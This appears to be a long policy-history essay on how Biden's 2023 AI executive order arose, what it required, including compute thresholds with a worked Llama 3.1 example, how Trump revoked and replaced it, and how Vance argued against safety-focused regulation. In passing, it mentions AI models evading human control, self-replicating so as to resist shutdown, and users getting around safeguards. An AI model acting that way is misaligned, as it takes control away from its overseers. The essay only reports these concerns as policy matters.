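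Biden was less guarded than usual that day. He opened with "I'm the AI" and called the expected pace of change "an astounding revelation to me, quite frankly". He also said that new technologies "don't have to, but can" pose a threat to democracy, which is a little firmer than his "could be" in April but still conditional.

### Reed's account and the Tom Cruise film

The best-known description of Biden's feelings comes from Reed's interview with the Associated Press, published on the morning of the signing in *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). Reed said that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and bad poetry written by AI. He had also heard voice cloning, which Reed called "incredible and terrifying" because three seconds of somebody's speech were enough to fake an entire conversation. According to Boak and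 O'Brien, this led Biden to make labeling AI-generated material a priority, and he wanted to stop criminals from phoning older people in a relative's voice.

One weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat, Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which Tom Cruise fights a rogue AI called the Entity. Near the start of the film, the Entity destroys a submarine and kills everyone aboard. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI going wrong, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

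Reed's sentence takes it for granted that Biden was worried before the film started. Other outlets soon lost this point:

- Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order.
- *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023), on a Military.com site, attributed to a White House official the claim that the film had partly inspired Biden's AI policy.
- The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* put the beginning of his concern after the film.
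- Millard, in an opinion column, wrote that it might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise".

All four were working from the same interview, so four articles are no better evidence than one.

The dates also rule out the strongest version of the claim. The film opened on 12 July 2023, but Biden had already talked about machines overtaking human thinking on 1 June. The voluntary commitments published on 21 July announced that his staff were already developing an executive order (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Even the Fortune article noted that the order had been months in the making and that it was unclear when Biden saw the film. The film may have made a danger he had heard about from scientists more vivid, but Reed's remarks don't support a stronger claim.

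### Who briefed them

Biden heard about AI from many people in 2023. *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) reports that his science council discussed it with him privately in April. His Cabinet discussed it at two meetings, and at one of them somebody asked ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, which it couldn't do. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist told him how AI might help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme floods. He had also tried ChatGPT himself, according to a White House official in a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

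In San Francisco, Biden met eight experts from universities and advocacy groups, according to *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (Boak, 2023). They included Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Biden told reporters that he had "a lot to learn". He was also in the area to raise money, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had hosted one of his fundraisers the day before. Four months later Biden put reporting duties on companies like Microsoft, so the money evidently didn't buy an exemption, though large companies may not have minded such duties much.

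Reed had close ties to two of the guests: he had advised Steyer's organisation and, in 2018, helped set up Tristan Harris's. That spring Harris and two colleagues had come to the White House to warn Reed that AI would soon be able to exploit security flaws in code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Harris said society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media. Reed told the profile's author that the meeting had strengthened his view that AI could shake the foundations of American life.

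The three-second figure is a small clue to how the worry spread. Harris used it with Reed, Reed used it with the Associated Press, and Biden used it at the signing. Biden could have heard it elsewhere, but a president's alarm about a technology may begin with someone his staff already trusts.

NBC News reported in November 2023 that Obama had also spent about five months quietly helping the White House with its AI strategy at Biden's request, talking to technology companies and senior aides. In 2016 Obama had thought general AI was a long way off, yet seven years later he was helping Biden write controls for it. A change in the technology explains that shift better than the two presidents' different temperaments do, which makes it harder to attribute their policies to temperament.

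Obama's briefings in 2016 had been reassuring, while some of the scientists Biden met were very worried, so the two presidents would have sounded different even if they had been equally cautious.

### How far to trust the aides

No reporters were in the room with Reed and his colleagues. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Boak and O'Brien report that Biden's final review of the order, planned for 30 minutes, lasted 70 in a week that included a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas. In San Francisco, Biden told the advocates to take as long as they needed.

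Biden's aides also had an executive order to promote, and these stories appeared on the day he signed it. He was 80 and running for re-election, so they had good reason to portray him to the Associated Press as curious, energetic and up to date.

Some of the account can be checked against Biden's own words. At the signing he digressed to say that he had watched a fake of himself and thought, "When the hell did I say that?" He then told the audience that a clone could fool them as well as their families. This supports Reed's description of the voice cloning, though Biden was speaking only hours after the interview appeared. Better evidence for the long meetings comes from April, before there was an order to promote, when Biden told his science advisers that as vice president he had always kept their predecessors late because he wanted to learn more.

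Biden's worries are harder to separate from Reed's. Reed had been Biden's chief of staff during his vice presidency, and Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office, called Reed the president's "avatar" on technology. In the profile, Reed said that voice cloning kept him up at night and that the White House was as worried about scammers as about homemade bioweapons. He attributed the same fears to Biden. Perhaps the two men agreed after years of working together, or perhaps Reed noticed the reactions from Biden that matched his own. Reed has since become head of AI at Common Sense Media, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*, so he still works on the causes he brought to the White House.

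Reed's examples were mostly fakes and fraud. Biden, speaking without much of a script in June, had talked about machines that think for themselves. Apart from the film, Reed's account was less alarming on this point than Biden's own public remarks. An aide who wanted to exaggerate Biden's fear of a runaway AI could easily have quoted those remarks. Reed didn't, which makes him a bit more believable.

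### Harris and the harms of the present

Harris introduced Biden at the signing but emphasized threats that already existed: "algorithmic discrimination, data privacy violations, and deep fakes". Two days later, on 1 November 2023, she spoke at the US embassy in London while Britain was hosting an international summit largely about the dangers of the most advanced models. She acknowledged that AI might endanger humanity's existence through cyberattacks or bioweapons, but argued that present harms could feel existential too, for instance to an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted governments to address the whole range of harms, present and potential.

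Biden's fear of rogue machines and Harris's concern with discrimination can be explained in large part by their jobs. In 2023 Harris handled many of the meetings with civil rights leaders and consumer groups, while Biden dropped in on company heads and listened to scientists, though he saw some advocates as well. Each had an audience that wanted to hear about particular dangers. Biden's signing speech, with civil rights leaders in the room, was much closer to Harris's than to what he had said beside Sunak.

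Harris's wording is no more reliable than Biden's as a guide to private belief. At the signing she said that "technology with global impact requires global action". Five months later she used almost the same sentence in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (Harris, 2024), which welcomed a resolution on AI. Presumably, staff wrote the line and she was happy to keep it.

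Members of the Democratic coalition differed over which AI risks to emphasise. Boak and O'Brien report that labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House hard to address AI's "real-world harms". Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in the summer of 2023 that she and her allies were working to keep attention on problems such as biased algorithms, and was "thrilled" with the result. Others in and around the administration worried more about weapons, or about catastrophes that had not happened yet, and the order had something for each group. Reed said his job was to "lose sleep over both" present and future harms, and that he thought Biden believed both sides were right.

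That view could be sincere, since both kinds of harm can be real, but it was also the most convenient one for a president who needed both groups. The coalition probably explains why Biden's signing speech covered so many harms, and why he brought up bias in his prepared remarks on AI in April, June, July and October 2023. But his June remarks about machines thinking for themselves came from the scientists and company heads he had been meeting, and no large Democratic interest group was asking him to make them.

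## Legal texts: Biden's order, its revocation and what remained

Biden's signing speech covered many dangers, but his executive order put new duties on private companies for only a few of them. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is more than 30 pages long, and most of it directs federal agencies to write reports, guidelines and plans. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) called it the most comprehensive of the AI orders that three presidents had issued since 2016.

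### The models it covered

Biden's staff needed a legal name for the models that worried them, and they chose *dual-use foundation model*. "Dual-use" is a term from export control for things with both civilian and military uses. To fit the definition, a model had to:

- learn from broad data, generally by predicting missing pieces of that data rather than from examples labelled by people
- contain at least tens of billions of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs
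- work across a wide range of contexts
- perform very well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping amateurs get weapons, hacking automatically or evading human control, or need only easy changes to do so

Adding safeguards did not exempt a company's model from the definition. This was sensible, because users often get around safeguards, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can retrain the model to ignore the safeguards.

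The definition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows whether a model can help with a biological weapon until somebody has built and tested it. Companies do know beforehand how much computing they plan to buy, so Biden's staff used computing power as a stand-in for danger. Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

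### A worked example: Llama 3.1

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters times the number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct that parameter.

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that had learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is:

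6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Llama 3.1's training compute was therefore about 38% of the general threshold. A model of the same size would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens to cross it.

The order had a separate threshold for *computing clusters*, large groups of connected chips in one data centre. Owners had to report the location and total power of any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs about 10¹⁵ at the precision normally used for training, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Meta used up to 16,000 to train Llama 3.1. A cluster at the threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would take 10⁶ seconds, or a little under 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs often reach less than half that speed, so a month is more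 realistic.

One of the largest openly available models of 2024 fell well short of both thresholds. Biden's staff seem to have been aiming at the next generation of models, which fits the idea that events, or at least expected events, drove the policy. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that companies could easily accept a threshold above nearly everything on the market. The numbers don't show which explanation is right. But the reporting duty also applied to companies that only intended to build such a model, so a company could have had to report long before its model exceeded a threshold.

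The number of operations used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. A biological model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, would pass the lower threshold, at 1.2 × 10²³ operations, although it has too few parameters to fit the definition. A year later, in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden listed "compounding algorithmic improvements" among the causes of recent progress. These let companies get the same abilities from less computing, so each year a fixed threshold misses more models that are dangerous. The order required Commerce to keep the criteria up to date for this sort of reason.

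### What companies had to report

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Under it, he told Commerce to require these companies to report regularly on:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from intruders
- who owned and held the model's *weights* (another word for parameters), and how they guarded them
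- how the model did in *red-team tests*, in which people deliberately try to find its flaws, and what the company did to meet safety objectives

Biden also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance on those tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

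Self-replication matters because a model that could copy itself to other computers would be hard to shut down. Biden rarely mentioned loss of control after June 2023, but his staff kept it in the rules, so a president's silence about a risk does not necessarily mean that his government has forgotten it.

The reporting duty was fairly light. It gave the government information but no power to stop a release, and it did not require companies to get a licence. Until NIST issued its guidance, a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no results to report.

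### Cloud computing

Because a foreign company can rent a cluster instead of building one, Biden told Commerce to propose rules for American *cloud providers*, companies that rent out computing power. The providers would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resold American computing power would have to pass on the same information, verify their customers' identities, and record their names, addresses, telephone numbers, email and internet addresses, and means of payment.

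The legal basis for these rules came from presidents of both parties. Obama had declared a national emergency over cyberattacks in April 2015, and Trump had added to it with an order on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Biden's staff extended both to AI. Party differences alone would not predict this, although the parties have often agreed on security against foreign hackers.

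### Workers, civil rights and privacy

The parts of the order that labour and civil rights groups cared about most used weaker verbs. On workers, Biden asked for two reports within 180 days, one on AI's effects on the labour market and one on how agencies could support workers it displaced. The Labor Department was to publish best practices for employers, and other agencies were then to "consider" encouraging their use. The department also had to remind employers of their existing legal duty to pay workers for all their hours, even when AI monitors their work.

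On civil rights, the attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance and crime prediction. The Agriculture Department had to give states guidance on AI in public benefits, including when applicants could appeal to a human. The Labor Department had to write guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring. Biden only "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to look for bias in lending, because his definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the bureau.

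The privacy section was mostly about the government's own behaviour. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers. NIST had to write guidelines on *differential privacy*, a mathematical method for publishing facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about an individual member.

These sections still had substance, because guidance can show companies how officials will apply existing law. Biden also told OMB to set minimum practices for agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety, such as checking for discrimination and letting people challenge a decision. But the new duties on companies mainly concerned weapons, hacking and foreign customers, while the Democratic coalition's largest groups mostly got guidance and studies. One would expect the opposite if the coalition had written the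 order by itself. A more mundane explanation is that the Defense Production Act is a defence law and is hard to apply to tenant screening.

### The revocation and the order that followed

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Biden's order is 59th in its list of 78 revocations. The opening justifies the whole list by citing diversity programmes, open borders, "climate extremism" and inflation, but not AI. To carry out the revocations, Trump told agency heads to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion), an instruction that does not obviously apply to a rule about computing clusters.

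Trump included the AI order in the list deliberately. Before the inauguration, the Institute for Law & AI noted that he had promised to rescind it on his first day. Even if the order had stayed in force, its civil rights section would have been weakened, because it relied on Biden's orders on racial equity and policing, which were on the same list.

The list omitted order 14141, on building data centres for AI, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of the notes to the federal code, dates the order's revocation to 23 July 2025, so Trump left it in force for six months.

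Trump's own AI order followed on 23 January. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) is two pages long and has one sentence of policy, about "global AI dominance". It required the science adviser, the national security adviser and the special adviser for AI and crypto (a post Trump had given to the venture capitalist David Sacks) to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, change or cancel any action that stood in the way of that goal.

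The repeal was partial, because officials could keep anything they considered harmless or useful. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, similarly describes the new policy as not necessarily hostile to all guardrails.

### What ended and what continued

Trump revoked Biden's order 448 days after it was signed. Most of its deadlines had fallen within the first year, so the revocation mainly affected its ongoing duties.

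| Part of Biden's policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Company reports on models and clusters | Biden's instruction to Commerce ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Detailed rules on reporting and cloud providers | Commerce proposed both in 2024 but had finished neither when Biden left |
| NIST guidance on the risks of generative AI | NIST published it in July 2024 |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce renamed it in June 2025 |
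| OMB's memos on agencies' use of AI | OMB replaced them in April 2025 |
| Order 14141 on data centres | Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
| National security memorandum | Trump replaced it in June 2026 |

The end of the reporting duty was the largest loss for anyone worried about catastrophic risk. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later president could bring the duty back with a new order.

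NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, is older than Biden's order and did not depend on it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the framework remains in effect.

According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, NIST had also set up the AI Safety Institute in January 2024 in response to the order. The order does not mention an institute, so revoking it did not close the institute. In his national security memorandum, Biden made the institute the government's main contact for AI companies that volunteered their models for safety testing before and after release. Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it as industry's main contact for testing.

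The word "safety" had become a liability by then. *From Turing to Tomorrow* quotes an observer's view that the term "AI safety" had been "poisoned". After Trump's election victory, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute but did not change its basic aims. The American institute also kept much of its work after its name changed. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that Trump's second administration similarly avoided the language of safety across AI policy but kept much of the substance. For example, Trump's first administration began export controls on advanced chips in 2020, Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times, and Trump's second administration signalled that it would simplify rather than abolish them.

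Parts of the OMB memos also survived. Government Technology describes the originals as guidance on how agencies should govern, buy and manage the risks of AI, and Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise them. M-25-21, which replaced the main memo, kept the chief AI officers that Biden's order had required in each agency. It also kept minimum safeguards for the riskiest uses, which it called "high-impact AI" instead of Biden's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of federal grants, notes that neither version applied to grant programmes.

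Party politics explains the changes in names better than the changes in content. New officials were eager to drop Biden's wording, but they found that a government using AI still needs someone in charge of it in each agency. The main exception is the requirement that companies file reports, which ended.

### The national security memorandum

Biden's order had called for the national security memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, but the memorandum was a separate document and remained in force when Trump revoked the order. On his first day in office, Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to cancel. The Institute for Law & AI had expected some continuity, because presidents of different parties often keep each other's security policies and parts of the memorandum resembled what Trump had done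 in his first term.

Biden's memorandum stayed in force for more than 16 months. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Trump then replaced it with NSPM-11. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), his staff called Biden's version "outdated" and complained of "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers. The new memorandum barred commercial vendors from switching off systems that soldiers depend on. It came a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which suggests that this dispute may have mattered as much as Trump's older quarrel with Biden.

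In its fact sheet for the June 2026 testing order, the White House wrote that Trump had "eliminated" Biden's AI policies, which it called harmful, "immediately upon returning to office". Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, but one of the most important of these policies remained in legal force until that June, well over a year later.

### Four opening clauses

Trump had signed two orders on AI in his first term. Their openings are very different from the one he signed in 2025.

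| Order | Main aim | Concerns named beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, February 2019 | American "leadership" in AI | Public trust, civil liberties, privacy, American values, foreign acquisition of technology |
| Trump, December 2020 | Use of AI in government that "fosters public trust" | Privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, American values |
| Biden, October 2023 | Governing AI "safely and responsibly" | Fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition, national security |
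| Trump, January 2025 | "Global AI dominance" | "Ideological bias or engineered social agendas" |

The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) set up a national programme of research, training and technical standards. In it, Trump committed the government to "sustain and enhance" America's leadership in AI, and his January 2025 order used the same verbs for America's dominance. Whoever drafted the later order may have worked from the earlier one, keeping the verbs but leaving out the protections for civil liberties and privacy that had gone with them.

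Trump's two first-term orders each mention civil liberties at least five times, while his January 2025 order doesn't mention them at all. The words "safe" and "trustworthy" appear in the 2025 order only in the title of the Biden order that Trump had just revoked.

In the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), Trump gave agencies nine principles for their own use of AI. Agencies should use AI where the benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", understand its outputs, test it regularly, and be able to "disengage, or deactivate" a system that did not behave as intended. They had to list their uses of AI, publish most of the list, and fix or retire any that broke the principles. In *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the White House said the order would "foster public trust in this critical technology".

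Biden kept the 2020 order and built on it, giving his chief AI officers duties that came from it and updating its list of AI uses. Unlike the union notices, which each new president reversed within a month, AI policy at first survived a change of president. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) summarises an argument by the policy analyst Adam Thierer that Obama and Trump, in his first term, shared a "light touch" approach that put growth ahead of restrictions. The parties seem to have diverged later, after AI became powerful enough to be worth fighting over.

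The law firm Jones Walker called the differences between Trump's 2019 and 2025 orders "striking", noting that the earlier one balanced innovation against civil liberties and the later one was much shorter and more deregulatory. These differences count against a purely personal explanation, since Trump signed both orders and a stable attitude to risk should not produce such a change in vocabulary. A change of staff explains at most part of the difference. Sacks was new, but Michael Kratsios worked on AI policy in Trump's first White House and returned as his science adviser in the second.

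The orders should be compared with caution because they did different jobs. The 2020 order governed the federal government's own use of AI, where civil rights are an obvious concern, while the January 2025 order mainly started a review. According to Government Technology, a fact sheet from Trump's staff presented the new order as building on the earlier ones. Three months later, the older vocabulary reappeared in a less widely read document, OMB's M-25-21, which has "Public Trust" in its title.

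Biden's language also varied with the document, so a change in wording doesn't show that he himself had become bolder. In his 2023 order, he put safe and responsible development first. A year later, in NSM-25, whose readers were generals and intelligence officials, he warned that without responsible speed the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", and he called the immigration of skilled AI workers a national security priority.

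Still, the type of document probably doesn't fully explain Trump's change. His order's one-sentence policy could have included the word "safe", and the Council on Foreign Relations took that sentence as the administration's "broad approach" to AI the day after he signed the order. Trump most likely left the word out because Biden had used it in the title of his own order.

### Counting what the texts contain

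*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorted the risks named in government rules and company policies into a taxonomy with four levels of detail. At the third level, it identified 16 categories of risk in Biden's order. One of these, the displacement and disempowerment of workers, appeared in no other regulation or company policy in the study. It contained four specific harms: weaker workers' rights, worse jobs, excessive surveillance and disruption of the labour force.

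This is decent evidence of party influence on the text. Labour unions are part of the Democratic coalition, and Biden's order was the only document in the comparison to list these harms. But the quoted passage comes from the order's statement of principles, and the section on workers meant to act on it mostly called for reports. A category count gives a statement of principle the same weight as a legal duty. The study's broad headings for the order, such as economic harm, deception and privacy, also omit loss of control, although the order's central definition includes evading human oversight.

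AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI policies, tags Biden's order with 9 risk factors and 22 governance strategies. A second editor has not yet checked the tags. The database also classifies the order as applying mainly to government rather than to companies, as most of its clauses do.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) measure what AI policies emphasise instead of counting risks. They combined expert opinion with computer analysis of wording to score policies on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A score shows how closely a text's language matches a goal, not whether the policy would achieve it. The method would suit a comparison of Trump's first-term and second-term orders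 because it can show a shift from rights to industrial policy without anyone having to select quotations. They also warn that every such framework depends on value judgements about what to measure and how to weigh it.

None of these methods can identify who wanted a clause. Biden's order covers easier visas for AI researchers, technology competitions for veterans' health care, help for small businesses, plans for the electricity grid under climate change, and a request that regulators use AI to block unwanted robocalls. Biden is unlikely to have thought of all these himself. Departments, advocates and companies had months to ask for a paragraph, and a president loses little by agreeing to one more. The order's length is therefore evidence of how many people his staff consulted, and only weak evidence of how worried he was.

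Trump's order of January 2025 had less room for additions, so its omissions are a bit more informative than those of a 30-page text. Whoever drafted it chose to write about dominance and leave out safety, and Trump was willing to sign it. But he signed it in his first week, so staff could have drafted it before he took office and may have chosen the words themselves.

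## Prepared statements of the reversal: Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 Trump made AI dominance national policy in a single sentence and gave few reasons for it. His administration set out the reasons at greater length in Vance's speech to foreign leaders in Paris on 11 February and in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July. Like executive orders, such texts are better evidence of what an administration has agreed on than of what anyone in it personally thinks. Vance's speech can be compared with what he said about AI as a senator and with his unscripted answers to questions about it three months after Paris.

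### The speech in Paris

The Paris AI Action Summit was the third major international meeting on AI (Deseret News, 2025). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted it. The first was the British summit of 2023, during which Harris gave her London speech. Governments started the series after the release of ChatGPT to discuss safety, but the meetings were already becoming less about safety (Shivaram, 2025), and Vance pushed in the same direction.

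According to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), Vance told the leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which was "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said that people at conferences on new technology were often "too risk averse", and that he had never encountered a breakthrough that so clearly called for the opposite.

Vance gave four priorities, which the law firm Mintz also summarises in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025):

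- to keep American AI the "gold standard" and make the United States other countries' preferred partner
- to avoid excessive regulation, which could kill the industry "just as it's taking off"
- to keep AI free from ideological bias and stop governments from using American AI for censorship
- to follow a "pro-worker growth path", so that AI creates jobs

The best-known line of the speech, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", comes from a passage about electricity. Vance had just complained that friendly countries were closing down industry and driving reliable power off their grids, and he went on to say that the winners would be whoever built power plants and chip factories. He was dismissing people who worry about safety, but his main complaint there was about energy policy.

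His warning to Europe was mostly about older technology too. He said foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He named two European Union laws: the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law. He didn't name the EU's AI Act, although its first bans had taken effect nine days earlier.

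On work, he promised that AI would make Americans more productive, and that they would receive higher wages, better benefits and a "seat at the table" in major federal decisions. He said schools would teach students to supervise AI tools, and a well-trained workforce, combined with limits on immigration, would bring back jobs that companies had moved abroad. He mentioned no money or programme for this. His strongest claim, that AI "will never replace human beings", seems to have been improvised in reply to something Modi had said. Later, in what sounds like the script, he said only that almost all of the most immediate uses of AI supplement people's work.

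### Who asks for safety rules

In his most developed argument, Vance told the leaders that the most aggressive demands for regulation very often came from companies already ahead in the market. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

Regulation can hurt small firms more than large ones. Compliance costs money even for a tiny firm, so where a large company hires more lawyers, a small one may have to give up. Vance's example was the GDPR, which he said had led some smaller firms to block European users. His argument also had some merit in AI, since Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 to require licenses for the most powerful models.

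The argument that AI companies wanted safety rules in order to keep out small competitors was weaker by 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties only on developers of the most expensive models. Some of the most insistent warnings also came from academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had no market share to protect. And a danger may be real even if a company has a commercial motive for mentioning it.

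The argument worked well politically because both wings of Trump's coalition could agree with it. The populist right distrusts large technology companies, and the venture investors of the technology right make money from small companies that hope to replace them. Vance promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech" and everyone else. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had popularised "little tech" the year before. The wording suggests he or his speechwriters had been listening to investors, but he would have had good reason to make the same argument to populist voters who had never heard of the firm.

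### The risks Vance accepted

Vance did treat some risks as real. He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American models and chips from theft. He also warned that buying subsidised technology from such governments would let them into a country's information systems. At the United Nations five months earlier, Biden had also warned about dictators' use of AI. Vance worried too that a few "massive players" would use AI to censor people or control their thoughts, citing image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man.

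All of these dangers depend on who controls the technology. Vance did not mention biological weapons, discrimination in hiring or lending, or AI that escapes human control. He closed with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones, and suggested that AI was similar. A sword can't act on its own, so the comparison leaves out the risk of losing control of AI.

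Just after the story, Vance said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window, but focus matters". This was milder than his opening. Hodges (2025) quoted it in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a favourable column for the conservative Daily Signal. He was claiming that leaders paid too much attention to danger, which a person could believe while still thinking some of the dangers serious.

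### The declaration and the reactions

Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to a Reuters report cited by Deseret News. The statement called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe, and sustainable for people and the planet. About 60 countries signed it, including China.

Britain also refused to sign, because its government thought the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. Those are nearly the opposite of the reasons one would expect from Vance's speech. Vance did not discuss the statement in his speech, so the American reasons are less clear, although words like "inclusive" and "sustainable" were unlikely to appeal to an administration that was cancelling diversity and climate programmes. The statement was not binding, and refusing to sign it is weak evidence of indifference to catastrophic risk.

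Supporters of light regulation welcomed Vance's speech. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, praised a "full-throated rejection" of risk-averse European regulation. Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI mainly as a safety issue.

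Others were less happy. AP News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) described Vance's speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Amodei called the summit itself a missed opportunity, partly because he thought it had given AI's security risks too little attention. In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, found some of the speech's main themes roughly as expected. He was encouraged by what Vance said about AI security but concerned about some other passages.

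Aaron Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, described Vance in Paris as an "AI Sales Rep" and thought his core message was not unreasonable. That is probably the best description of the speech as evidence of his views, since a sales representative would give much the same pitch whether or not he loved the product. According to AP News' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025), it was also Vance's first foreign policy speech as vice president, which made it a poor occasion for voicing private doubts.

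### What Vance said as a senator

Some of the speech reflected Vance's own earlier views, however. In July 2024, as a senator from Ohio, he told a Senate hearing on privacy and AI that the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress warning of terrible dangers and asking for quick regulation. He worried that such rules would help the leading companies at consumers' expense. He made the same argument in Paris seven months later, but at the hearing he was not yet representing a Trump administration. He still had reason to consider Trump's opinion, since Trump chose him as running mate four days after the hearing.

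In March 2024, Vance had written on X that AI undoubtedly had risks, that left-wing bias was one of the biggest, and that the solution was open source, meaning models that anyone can download and change. He complained about bias again in Paris, and the Action Plan also supported open models.

Vance had also been a venture capitalist and had worked for a firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, who later helped fund his Senate campaign. In Paris he said that, "at a personal level", he was most excited by AI's basis in the physical economy, and he contrasted the "world of bits" with the "world of atoms". Thiel has drawn the same contrast for years. Vance may have learned it from him, or Thiel may have backed a man who already thought that way. Either way, Vance's enthusiasm for technology predates his vice presidency, so the office can't fully explain it.

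In March 2025 Vance told a conference held by Andreessen Horowitz that he belonged to both the technology optimists and the populists, and that innovation and good wages went together. This seems a fair description of his politics, though he also had a reason to say it because he needed the support of both groups.

### The interview in Rome

The best evidence of what Vance thought about AI's dangers is an interview he gave the columnist Ross Douthat at the American embassy in Rome in May 2025, shortly after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. The New York Times published it as a podcast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Most of the interview was about faith and immigration, but early on Vance said that some people on the right thought him "insufficiently committed" to the free market, which he regarded as a tool and not the purpose of politics.

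Zvi Mowshowitz, who is generally very worried about AI, quotes the part about AI at length in his newsletter *AI #117*. Vance was still optimistic about jobs. He said there were more bank tellers than when banks introduced cash machines, and that truck drivers might sleep better and earn more when AI drove the long motorway stretches. Mowshowitz objected that companies with self-driving trucks would employ fewer drivers, and that workers can't keep moving to new jobs if AI learns those as well. The teller example is also outdated, because the number of tellers rose for decades after the first cash machines but has been falling since about 2010.

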